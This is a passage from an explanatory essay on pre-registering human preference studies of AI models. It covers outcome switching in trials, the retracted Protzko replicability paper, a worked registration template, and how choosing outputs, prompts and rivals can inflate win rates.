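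These trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one discrepancy. Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as a discrepancy only if it was undeclared.

They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, although the guidelines they had endorsed don't allow for that.

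An undeclared change isn't necessarily cherry-picking, and Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether the changes favoured the treatments. They cite an earlier review of 27 similar audits, eight of which looked at the effect on significance. In those eight, switching outcomes favoured significant results in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see the outcomes authors had left out.

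COMPare is sometimes hard to reconcile with the heart trials, where registration coincided with a sharp fall in positive results. This may be partly because the two studies measured different things. Kaplan and Irvin worked out the result for each trial's declared main outcome themselves, so researchers could not raise the count of positive results by emphasising something else. Goldacre and colleagues looked at what researchers chose to report. Registration may therefore do more to help determined readers check a trial's results than to stop researchers from reporting selectively.

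### A registered study with an unregistered headline

An embarrassing failure came from people who promote pre-registration. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published a paper claiming in its title that high replicability of new findings in social and behavioural science "is achievable". Labs at four American universities had spent six years discovering 16 findings and trying to replicate them, according to UC Santa Barbara, which was one of the four. They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, and credited practices such as large samples and pre-registration (*More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research*, 2023). One co-author was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which campaigns for pre-registration.

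The researchers stated in the paper that they had pre-registered all their confirmatory tests and analyses, including those for the project as a whole. *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) presents this statement alongside Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer's objection that the registration did not include the headline analysis.

According to Bak-Coleman and Devezer in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the researchers had planned a different study, to test a "decline effect", the idea that merely investigating a phenomenon makes it weaker in later studies. Their data did not support it. They moved most of those results to the supplement and wrote the article about replicability, using measures and analyses they had not registered.

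*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice lists several problems, including "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The notice appears in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) by Jessica, a computer scientist who served as a reviewer in the investigation. She also searched for the registrations the authors said they had made for their pilot studies and found only a handful.

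Because the original plan was public, the critics could show what the authors had changed, but only after the journal had published a false statement about the plan. The journal published it even though two reviewers had complained that the paper said too little about the pilots. A company could do the same with a preference evaluation by registering a test of accuracy, losing, and then announcing a win on tone from a "pre-registered study".

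Some selective reporting leaves no mismatch between the registration and the paper. Researchers can look at the data before registering the analysis that worked. They can also register several plans and cite only the one that succeeded. A developer who registered twelve comparisons separately would be as likely to find a false win as one who ran the same twelve without registering any. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that pre-registration cannot stop either practice. Some sites let researchers keep a registration private until they choose to release it, which protects their ideas but makes multiple registrations harder to detect.

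### The debate in language research

Pre-registration was rare in natural language processing in 2021, when van Miltenburg and colleagues argued for it. They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and found four papers that mentioned pre-registration, two of which shared their own registrations. They knew of no journal in the field that offered registered reports. Two large AI conferences hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2019 and 2021, but Søgaard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that these seemed to have changed little. More recent counts are hard to find, but some researchers do pre-register, as Hu and Tang did for their 2026 experiments on self-improvement loops.

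*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for preregistering behavioural experiments in which AI models replace human participants. To show how much room there is for selection, Vaccaro tested whether language models are swayed by an irrelevant number they have just seen, as people often are. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other settings, the results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could therefore pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

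However, Vaccaro is too optimistic about pre-registration's track record. The paper cites the comparison of 193 pairs as part of the evidence that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but that comparison found no clear difference in either.

Much of the argument against pre-registration comes from a paper by Søgaard and colleagues, written as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny (for) and Socart (against).

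Socart objects that pre-registration is slow, while language research moves quickly and its experiments are easy to repeat, so others soon correct a mistake. Vaccaro quotes an economist who similarly objects that registration makes little sense for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to try many and report one, which makes a record more necessary. Sharing the final code doesn't solve this, because the code contains only the version that worked. Human evaluations are also much harder to repeat than Socart assumes, as the ReproHum researchers found.

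The objection that pre-registration hinders exploratory work is more serious. Gelman and Loken themselves say that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance. Socart cites a well-known study of how a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages, in which the researchers could hardly have predicted which languages would matter. The usual reply is that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. Socart answers that if registration becomes prestigious, supervisors will steer students towards safe hypotheses that they can register.

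A little evidence on this question comes from psychology and neuroscience. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. The comparison could not include studies that nobody started because they didn't suit the format.

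Pre-registering a preference evaluation does little to restrict model development. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that a team could register only the human evaluation of its system's output. The developer of model A could experiment for months, choose a variant by any method, and register a plan just before collecting new votes. Socart also objects that most language research reuses existing datasets, which researchers may have examined before registering. That objection doesn't apply to votes collected after registration.

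Van Miltenburg and colleagues say that registration added little work to their own projects because an application for ethical approval covers much of the same material. Registered reports take more effort, but once a journal has accepted the plan, researchers don't have to rush to publish before a rival. Socart suspects that the forms will grow longer every year. As a compromise, Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring registration only for confirmatory research in which errors would have serious consequences, such as work on medical or legal systems. Most preference evaluations would be exempt under that rule. That seems reasonable for a comparison of two story-writing methods, but less so for a result that a hospital will use to choose between two systems for advising patients.

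Socart also argues that registration could make selection worse, because researchers who have publicly predicted a success will want to defend that prediction. Negative results are also hard to establish, since one failure doesn't prove that a method never works. This is a fair point about a claim such as "this technique helps", but it applies less to a preference evaluation with a fixed pair of systems, where a 50% win rate from a few thousand votes is an informative result.

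The remaining danger is that pre-registration gives false assurance, and the Protzko paper is the best evidence of this. Socart imagines Hippocrates examining ten wounded soldiers, noticing which of his two theories fits them, and then registering only that one. Vaccaro would make this harder by requiring researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot work and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. Researchers could lie on the form, but that would be a specific false statement, which a colleague or an old file could expose.

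An honestly registered study can still be a bad one. Jessica, who broadly sympathized with the open science movement before the Protzko affair, now advises readers not to expect its practices to make results solid science. If the min-p researchers had registered their choice of 0.1 for top-p, they would have followed their plan perfectly and still given the rival method almost no choice of words. A reviewer of a registered report might have asked them to change the setting before anyone rated a story.

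## What should be fixed before a preference study begins?

The developer of model A has picked the best of its ten variants, has money for new votes, and now wants to test the model properly against B. A registration for this study needs about a dozen entries, each precise enough that anyone with the published data could check whether the developer followed it. The indented entries below are an invented example.

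### The claim and the systems

> We will test the claim that people prefer A's answers to B's for everyday requests. The smallest win rate that would matter to us is 55%. A is variant 7, frozen on 1 March, and B is the rival's model, identified by its full dated version name. Both run on their makers' default settings with no added instructions, and we will generate all answers between 10 and 12 March. In pilot work, we tested ten variants of A against B with 200 votes each, and variant 7 scored highest, at 57.1%. None of those votes count in this study.

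The claim should specify the size of the advantage because, with enough votes, even a win rate of 50.5% becomes statistically significant. A win rate of 55%, for example, corresponds to a lead of about 35 rating points. Specifying the size in advance lets the developer work out how many votes to collect. It also makes a null result more useful, because the developer can say whether the study ruled out an advantage that large.

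Companies sometimes change a model without renaming it. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to register the full identifier (such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4"), the settings and the date of access. For a downloadable model, they should identify the exact file. Fixing the dates in advance also stops the developer from generating answers every month and keeping only those from the month in which B did worst.

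Readers can see from the pilot entry that 57.1% was the best of ten scores. A's true win rate is probably closer to 53%, by the earlier arithmetic.

### Prompts and raters

> A script draws 600 prompts at random from a named public collection. Before generating any answers, we remove only prompts that contain personal data, so greetings and test messages stay in. Each model answers each prompt once, and raters see that answer. Through Prolific, we recruit 120 adults who have used a chatbot in the past month. Each rater judges ten pairs of answers, and two raters judge each prompt. We ask, "Which answer would you rather have received?" and raters choose left, right or no preference.

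The first entry states in advance whether trivial prompts count. The developer registers the exact question because a vague plan to "measure preference" would allow a question about either tone or accuracy.

Rules for excluding raters are easy to leave vague:

> We will exclude low-quality raters.

In the earlier example, dropping two suspiciously fast raters raised A's win rate by nearly 3 points. Under this entry the developer could drop them or keep them, and could truthfully claim to have followed the plan either way. A better version leaves no choice:

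> We exclude all ten votes from any rater who spends less than 20 seconds on more than half of the pairs or fails either of two attention checks. A script applies this rule before anyone matches votes to models. A new rater replaces each excluded rater and judges the same pairs. We also report the result with all raters included.

Twenty seconds is somewhat arbitrary, but the developer can't adjust it after seeing whom it removes.

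### The outcome, the test and the number of votes

> Our primary outcome is A's win rate, counting a tie as half a win. Win rates without ties and for separate kinds of prompt are secondary. We will test whether A's win rate differs from 50%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with standard errors clustered by rater and by prompt. If the software cannot calculate these, we will cluster by rater alone and say so. We will collect 1,200 votes, and nobody will calculate a win rate before the last one arrives. If we have fewer by 30 April, we will stop and analyse those.

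Registering several outcomes without ranking them lets researchers choose the primary one later. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) registered three measures of how varied a group's writing was, then chose the primary one after registration to match earlier work. It disclosed the choice and reported the other two measures in an appendix, so readers can check whether the choice mattered. A developer could use the same freedom to pick the measure that favors its own model.

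The test needs a fallback because data often violate its assumptions. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) registered standard tests of averages, but the models' answers often bunched at the top or bottom of the scale. The study switched to other tests and, where none applied, used a simple description registered in advance for that case.

The number of votes follows from the 55%, which by Lee's formula takes about 1,050 independent votes to detect. If 30% of votes are ties and each counts as half a win, the scores vary less and about 740 are enough. But these votes are not independent, because each rater casts ten of them and each prompt receives two. Clustering allows for this in the test, and the developer can allow for it in the sample size by multiplying by

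1 + (10 − 1) × r₁ + (2 − 1) × r₂

where r₁ is the correlation between two votes by the same rater and r₂ the correlation between two votes on the same prompt. With r₁ = 0.05 and r₂ = 0.10, the multiplier is 1.55 and the study needs about 1,140 votes. Both correlations are guesses. If they are too low, the test is still valid but the study has less power.

With 1,200 votes, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so A needs to win roughly 53% of them for a statistically significant result. If A's true win rate is 53%, as the pilot suggests, the study has only an even chance of detecting the advantage. A 90% chance would take about 3,200 votes. The developer has to decide before voting starts whether detecting a 3-point advantage is worth collecting the extra votes.

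### Failed answers and null results

> If a request ends in an error or an empty answer, we repeat it up to three times with the same settings. If every attempt fails, that model loses both votes on the prompt (or ties, if both models fail). We show raters refusals like any other answer. We publish the number of retries, refusals and failures for each model. We post the result and all the votes on the registration page by 31 May, whatever the outcome. If the 95% interval includes 50%, we write that we found no clear preference. If its upper end is also below 55%, we add that any advantage is smaller than the one we said would matter.

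The rule for handling failures can decide the result. Suppose model A returns nothing for 30 of the 600 prompts and wins 53% of the rest. The developer would report a 53% win rate if it excluded the failures, but 50.4% if it counted them as losses.

A similar choice changed a result in *IatroBench* (2026), a registered test of whether language models leave out medical information. The researchers had planned to exclude empty answers and average the scores for each scenario, but they gave GPT-5.2's empty answers an omission score of 4 and analysed the responses individually. Under the registered analysis, five of the six models showed the predicted effect, but GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). Counting an empty answer as an omission is reasonable, and the researchers disclosed the change in a table comparing each planned test with the one they ran. Still, a reader can't tell whether they would have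 made the same change if it had hurt their hypothesis.

The publication entry sets a deadline for reporting a null result, which could otherwise stay "in preparation" for years. It also fixes how the conclusion will be worded. If the win rate were 51%, the interval would be about 48% to 54%, and the developer could rule out a 5-point advantage. If it were 52.5%, the interval would be 49.6% to 55.4%, which includes both no advantage and a 5-point one, so the developer would have to call the study inconclusive.

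### What existing templates add

Researchers can base these entries on the short AsPredicted form, which van Miltenburg and colleagues reprint. It covers whether any data exist yet, the hypothesis, the outcome measure, the conditions, the analyses, the exclusions, the sample size and anything else worth registering. The form works well for a psychology experiment, but it has no separate field for model versions, the choice of prompts or failed answers. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest further questions for language research, such as how researchers will pick the outputs they examine for errors.

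Vaccaro's template has fields for most of what is missing, including the exact text of every instruction to the model, the rules for retries and refusals, and the history of pilot tests. Researchers can also register a study in stages if they fix the decision rules first. For instance, A's developer could register that it will double the number of votes if more than half of the first 100 are ties. That rule is safe because it doesn't depend on which model is ahead.

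Vaccaro's simulation of how an irrelevant number sways language models shows why the template is so detailed. She got the 2,430 combinations by crossing nine models with three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive or nothing), three sizes of irrelevant number, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on an index where 0 means the number had no influence. The models' scores ranged from below 0 to above 1.

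The experimental subjects were AI agents, so the simulation doesn't measure how much human votes would vary. Some of the spread probably reflects real differences in how easily a number sways each of the nine models. But A's developer has much the same freedom over instructions and settings. Human votes make each attempt more expensive, but a developer can search cheaply with an AI judge and buy votes only for the winning configuration, so the pilot entry should also cover AI-judged tests.

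*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) builds registration into a six-phase procedure for AI evaluations. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, then register at the end of that third phase. They then collect data, analyse them and submit a final report that explains every departure from the plan. In the first phase, they separate the purpose of the evaluation from its technical objective. For A's developer, the purpose might be to decide whether to launch A, and the objective to measure its win rate against B. A reader who knows the purpose can judge whether 55% was a sensible threshold.

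The procedure lets evaluators adjust the analysis plan after a first look at the data, before they carry out the planned analysis. This is a weakness in preference studies because the evaluators have already seen the votes by then. They have to document the change, but the developer should also report the results of the analysis as originally registered.

Carro and colleagues also allow private registration, which suits a company with an unreleased model. Outsiders then have to rely on whoever holds the plan. They illustrate the procedure with five existing studies and one hypothetical one, so there is no evidence yet about whether it changes what evaluators report. They advise against using the procedure for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and routine tests.

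### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Registration works best when the data don't exist yet. That is hard to guarantee if a language model produces the data, because a researcher can run the whole study privately in an afternoon and register it the next day. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes running the confirmatory study on a model that hasn't been released at the time of registration, so that nobody can tune a prompt to it beforehand. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it with a list of eligible model families, and then uses the first eligible model released afterwards.

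They tested the idea on two labelling tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-written, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, where the second day should be chosen half the time. The researchers ran 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) on 20 models. They counted a false effect when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

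| Test | False effects on one model | Gone on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Registered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the peer reviews runs from 54% to 88%. Even when Thomas and colleagues assumed that a researcher would strategically register the most promising configuration, the protocol blocked at least 60% of false effects. In a separate check on the diaries, it detected real effects about as often as repeating the study on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

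The 73% for the diaries is only slightly above chance, since a model that guessed at random would score below 53 out of 100 about 69% of the time. Only about a quarter of all valid diary results reached the threshold, so a configuration that had "worked" on one model was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next. The protocol did remove the benefit of searching, as intended. But many of these false effects were probably noise, and a more deliberate manipulation might survive better.

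The protocol doesn't apply directly to the comparison of A and B. In the labelling tasks, a newer model can replace the one used as a measuring instrument, but a preference study measures the models themselves, so replacing A with its successor would answer a different question. The protocol is also designed to ensure that nobody can know the results in advance, which is already true of human votes before raters cast them.

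The protocol fits better when the claim is about a method. The min-p researchers could have registered their human study and run it on the next suitable model, which would have kept them from picking a model that happened to favour min-p. It would not have corrected their restrictive setting for top-p. The protocol could also cover AI judges or the choice of rival. For example, A's developer might register that B will be the first new model from a named competitor. An AI company shouldn't use its own next release this way, because its staff can test that model months before the public can. All of this is untested, since Thomas and colleagues studied only two-way labels, not free-form writing.

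### A registered study of readers' preferences

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) registered the preference study reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* and published a list of their departures from the plan. They asked 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate famous authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. AI models did the same task, at first with only instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

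Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt in random order, without knowing which was which, and had to choose one. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were college-educated people recruited through Prolific. The experts clearly preferred human writing to that of models given only instructions and examples. When the AI excerpt came from a fine-tuned model, the experts chose it 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality, and the general readers chose it 80% and 70% of the time.

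| | Registered plan | Published study |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers | 25 | 28 |
| General readers | 120 | 516 |
| Authors with a fine-tuned model | At least 10 | 30 |
| Repeated votes | Model allows for readers and prompts | Standard errors allow for readers only |
| Test of whether the two groups differ | None | Added |

The supplement to Chakrabarty and colleagues' study mentions an earlier analysis with fewer general readers, in which the two groups did not differ significantly after fine-tuning. With 516 general readers, they did (p = 0.021 for style). The researchers write that they neither applied nor broke a stopping rule, and that the extra readers make the findings more reliable. More readers do give more precise results, and the researchers may have had a good reason to recruit them, but a stopping rule exists to prevent researchers from adding participants after a nonsignificant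 result and testing again. The supplement labels the test as unregistered, while the abstract gives its p-value without that label. The general readers' preference for the fine-tuned excerpts is far too strong for the extra recruitment to explain.

The change in the statistical analysis may matter more. The researchers replaced the registered model because the software often failed to fit it, and they report similar estimates when it did fit. But the new analysis doesn't account for repeated prompts, and the 4,320 votes on fine-tuned writing concern only 30 AI excerpts, one per author. The AI's share of the quality votes varied widely between excerpts, from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro to 93% for Cheryl Strayed. The AI won a majority on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, so the overall result looks solid, although general readers cast seven-eighths of the votes. The experts' 58% for quality is less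 secure, because accounting for the small number of excerpts could raise its p-value of 0.010.

Researchers should also register the exact figure they will publish for the primary outcome. Chakrabarty and colleagues' headline figure for the experts' 74% is an odds ratio of 8.16, which they call an "8-fold preference", but 74% means odds of less than three to one. Their analysis enters each vote twice, once for the chosen excerpt and once for the rejected one, and comparing the two squares the odds (2.86² ≈ 8.2). This doesn't affect the p-values, but it makes the preference sound much stronger than it was.

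They also report generating a new excerpt when a fine-tuned model copied an author's words or left out required content. They call such cases rare but don't give a number. They then had GPT-4o correct the grammar and "any other awkward construction" in the fine-tuned models' excerpts. Neither step is on their list of departures from the plan. The 74% therefore measures readers' preference for a fine-tuned model with an automatic editor, which may be higher than for the model alone.

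## How should the prompts and outputs shown to raters be chosen?

A's developer promised in the registration that each model would answer each prompt once and that raters would see that answer. If the developer had instead generated five answers and shown raters one of them, the meaning of A's win rate would depend on how it chose that one.

### First, random or best

Showing raters the model's first output is fair because that is what a user normally gets. A random draw from several saved outputs is equally fair, since on average it is as good as the first, and it is a little harder to abuse. A developer who dislikes the first output can rerun the model and present the next output as the first. If the developer has to save all the outputs and publish the rule for drawing among them, other people can check whether the draw followed the rule.

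Showing raters only a model's best outputs can make it beat an identical model. Suppose A and B are the same model, and for each prompt the developer shows its favourite of five answers from A against a single answer from B. If raters had the same taste as the developer, A would win whenever the best of the six answers came from A, which happens 5/6 or 83% of the time. With N answers from A, the win rate is N/(N + 1). Real raters disagree with the developer and with each other, so the actual gain is smaller.

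Collecting new votes on the same answers doesn't remove this advantage, because the picked answers really are better than A's usual ones. The error is presenting the result as a measure of A's usual quality.

### When picking is part of the system

Some systems select from their own outputs. Parti, an image generator described in Google's *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), produces 16 images for each prompt, and a second model ranks them. A developer can fairly count such best-of-N selection as part of the system if it runs automatically and users get the same selection. The developer should also report the computation used, because if a system that ranks 16 images beats a rival that generates only one, the win may only show that more computation helps. When Parti's developers compared four sizes of their model, they used the same ranker for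 every size.

The number of candidates can be misleading if many are alike. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model write 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics. Only about 200 ideas per topic were distinct, so the ranker had far fewer than 4,000 real choices.

A program that picks the outputs should not also judge them. In *MIRAI* (2026), a model that scores research ideas picked the ones it scored highest from an AI-written set. When the same model was the judge, it preferred its own picks to a language model's in 96.3% of comparisons. When a language model was the judge, it preferred the language model's picks by 62% to 22%, with the rest tied. No people voted, so it is unclear which picks were better, but the 96.3% is almost worthless as evidence for the scoring model's picks.

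*PreviewDiff* (2026) used an automatic critic to guide the search for good images and videos, then asked nine people unfamiliar with the work to judge the results. Their votes can show whether people like the outputs the critic rates highly.

People sometimes pick among a model's outputs in real use too, as when someone asks a chatbot for five slogans and keeps one. A study can test this, but it is then testing the model and the person together, so the picker should resemble an ordinary user. If the developer's most experienced writer picks the slogans, the ratings will partly reflect that writer's skill.

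### How much a person's taste adds

Two experiments measured the effect of human picking by comparing it with an alternative. They used models now far out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest, but their designs are still useful.

In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professional poets and had it continue them. The researchers jointly chose the best continuation of each poem for one group of readers and drew one at random from the same outputs for the other. Each of the 384 people read ten pairs of poems and chose the one they preferred in each pair. Half of them knew which poem was human, which made no clear difference. Another 185 people tried to identify the human poem in each pair and could earn money for a correct answer.

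| | Random AI poems | AI poems the researchers picked |
|---|---|---|
| Readers preferred the AI poem | 33.1% | 37.7% |
| Readers correctly told the two apart | 65.5% | 53.7% |

Picking the poems raised GPT-2's win rate by 4.6 points (p = 0.005), far less than the arithmetic for identical models and a shared taste would suggest. It had a larger effect on whether readers could tell AI poems from human ones. Readers did clearly better than guessing on random poems but not on picked poems, where their accuracy was 53.7% (p = 0.07). According to the paper's subtitle, people "cannot differentiate" AI poetry from human poetry, but in this experiment that applied only to the picked poems. Even for those, the result is weak evidence that readers could do no better than chance.

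*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, reports that Köbis and Mossink found small differences between hand-picked and randomly chosen AI poems. "Small" is reasonable for readers' preferences but less so for their ability to detect AI poems, since hand-picking removed about three-quarters of their advantage over guessing. However, the comparison used ten pairs of poems per group, and another random draw might have produced a larger or smaller gap.

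Si and colleagues compared human and automatic selection of AI-generated research ideas. They recruited 49 experts in language research to write one idea each, and took 49 of the AI's ideas on matching topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the ideas in one AI group, and the study's first author ranked them in the other to estimate how good the AI's ideas could be at best. Seventy-nine experts then scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

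| Source of ideas | Novelty | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.84 | 4.68 |
| AI, ranked by AI | 5.64 | 4.85 |
| AI, ranked by the first author | 5.81 | 5.34 |

The AI's ideas scored higher for novelty whoever ranked them, and the first author's choices account for only 0.17 points of the final 0.97-point lead. Those choices account for 0.49 points of the 0.66-point lead in overall score. A paper that reported only the ideas the first author picked could have claimed that AI ideas were better overall, though that result was not quite significant (p = 0.06) when Si and colleagues averaged each idea's reviews. They reported all three groups, so readers can see that the overall result depends on who picked the ideas.

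The statistical tests compare each AI group with the human ideas, but don't compare the two AI groups with each other. The 0.49-point difference between them is about two standard errors, so the size of the first author's contribution is uncertain. The two groups also shared 17 ideas, so the first author's taste could affect only the other 32.

Reviewers' tastes differed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to sort ideas into the top and bottom quarters, the other half agreed with the sorting only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This disagreement may be why picking often adds much less than the N/(N + 1) formula predicts.

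### More recent studies

In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers picked 18 poems by an AI poet called Naomi Efron and matched them with 20 by established poets. Fifty readers judged six poems each. They labelled 52% of the AI poems and 54% of the human poems as written by a human, and the researchers concluded that the two were indistinguishable. With 150 judgments for each kind of poem, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so readers may have had some ability to tell the two apart.

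The researchers picked the poems to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics, and did not state quality as a criterion. But someone choosing between two similar poems can easily keep the better one. Without a comparison group of randomly drawn poems, like the one Köbis and Mossink used, readers cannot tell whether this affected the results.

*GPT Poetry* avoided cherry-picking by using the first five poems that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in the style of each of ten poets, regardless of the poems' quality. Its results therefore apply to the model's ordinary output.

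Outputs that raters like may not be useful. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) asked 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the earlier study, which took each about 100 hours. They let participants choose a topic but then assigned the idea at random, so that no one could pick the most promising ones. New reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing who or what had written the idea.

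The AI ideas' average overall score fell from 5.38 to 3.41, while the human ideas' score fell from 4.60 to 3.97. The AI ideas went from a clear lead to a small, statistically insignificant deficit. Among the 24 AI ideas, those with higher excitement scores before the research was done tended to get somewhat lower ones afterwards. That pattern may not be reliable with so few ideas, but it doesn't support choosing the most exciting proposals. A claim about research quality needs results from the research, because a preference study of proposals can only support claims about how they read.

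### Labels for selected samples

Developers often publish a few samples to show what a model can do, and some have disclosed how they chose them. The best-known sample from OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2 was a news story about English-speaking unicorns. *GPT-2* (2019), a blog post from the following month, reproduces the sample's label, "machine-written, 10 tries".

Reporting the number of tries helps, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Given ten tries, a model that writes a good story half the time will almost certainly produce at least one, but a model that does so only 10% of the time still has a 65% chance. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) partly addressed this by estimating that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about 50% of the time on familiar topics and could do poorly on technical ones.

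OpenAI also admitted to "meta-cherry-picking" because it had chosen the displayed samples by hand, though it believed they were not too unrepresentative. Readers therefore had to allow for selection among ten tries at each prompt and among the prompts themselves. In May 2019, OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model and settings. This was much more informative than a label because anyone could draw a random sample.

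Parti's developers explain in a section called "Growing a Cherry Tree" that many of their showcase images came from trying a prompt, looking at the results, rewording the prompt and trying again. For one complex prompt, they printed the intermediate versions with the best and worst of the model's eight top-ranked images at each step. Readers would have learned little about this process from the number of images generated from the final prompt, because most of the selection happened while the developers were rewording it.

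Papers on image generation now often include "uncurated" samples, meaning that nobody picked them by eye. The word usually covers only the outputs, so carefully chosen prompts can still make a model look better than it is. For example, Parti's developers called some images "non-cherry-picked" even though they had chosen which prompts to illustrate and an automatic ranker had chosen each image from 16 candidates.

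In a study of image generators reported in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a computer drew one of 1,000 subjects with equal probability for each vote and showed two grids of nine uncurated images of it. A grid also makes failures harder to hide than a single image does. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes. They preferred the retrained generators to the original versions, but still preferred real photographs to the best generator.

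Yang and colleagues let raters skip a pair without voting, which left some room for selection. If raters skip pairs that are hard to judge, the remaining votes will make the difference between the generators look larger than it is. The researchers also used the same rule to choose every generator's settings, picking those that gave it the best FID, an automatic score of how closely generated images resemble real ones. But they show that the images with the best FID don't always look best, so some generators may have looked worse than they could have.

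### Choosing the prompts

Suppose A beats B in 70% of votes on travel plans but only 40% of votes on mathematical proofs. If travel plans make up a share w of the prompts, A's overall win rate is

70% × w + 40% × (1 − w) = 40% + 30% × w

| Share of travel plans | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 46% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 80% | 64% |

The developer can make either model win by changing the mix of prompts, without altering any outputs or votes. Collecting more votes makes the 64% more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 46%. The overall figure is meaningful only if the mix matches some real use, and for someone who needs proofs, the relevant figure is the 40%.

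Parti's developers, for example, compared it with a simple program that searched the training images for the closest match to each prompt. They used 1,000 random prompts from MS-COCO, an existing collection of captioned photographs, and PartiPrompts, a harder set they wrote themselves. Five people judged each pair of images, and the majority decided the winner.

| Prompts | Parti's images more realistic | Parti's images closer to the prompt |
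|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 45.2% | 55.2% |
| PartiPrompts | 63.2% | 75.9% |

Changing the prompts reversed the result on realism. Parti's developers sensibly explain that a search can often find a photograph of an ordinary scene but not one of a map of the United States made out of sushi. Developers have good reasons to write their own prompts if existing ones are too easy or miss an important use. But they also know what their model does well, so they should report results on prompts from elsewhere too, as Parti's developers did.

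Drawing prompts at random from a defined population leaves less to the developer's judgment. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), a computer drew real clinical questions at random from a bank and gave each expert up to 18 in their own specialty. It also randomly chose which two of four AI systems would answer each question.

Matching questions to specialists makes the votes better informed, but it also makes the mix of questions depend on who signs up. If heart specialists cast half the votes, half the votes would be on heart questions, even if those made up only a tenth of the question bank. Researchers can correct this by calculating a win rate for each specialty and weighting it by that specialty's share of the bank. A's developer could similarly weight its win rates by what users ask for. If half its votes concerned travel plans but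 only a fifth of its users' requests did, weighting would lower A's win rate from 55% to 46%.

The quality of a random draw also depends on the population it comes from. Drawing from a published benchmark, as *PreviewDiff* did, prevents a developer from choosing individual prompts, but the developer still chooses the benchmark. A company's own logs may match its customers' needs better, but outsiders usually can't inspect the logs.

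Some evaluators keep only prompts that separate the models, because clearer differences take fewer votes to detect. This can exaggerate a lead even if the evaluator doesn't care who wins. Suppose raters choose A's answer 90% of the time on 20% of prompts, choose B's 90% of the time on another 10%, and are evenly split on the rest. A's win rate across all prompts is 54%. If the evaluator drops the prompts on which raters are evenly split, A's measured win rate is 63%. Using other models' results to choose the prompts avoids tailoring them to A and B, but the win rate would still describe only prompts that separate models unusually well.

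### Choosing the rival

A weak opponent can produce a high win rate even when the prompts and outputs are chosen fairly. The min-p study, for example, compared min-p with top-p at a restrictive setting. Comparisons with human work leave even more room to pick a weak opponent because people vary so much in skill and effort.

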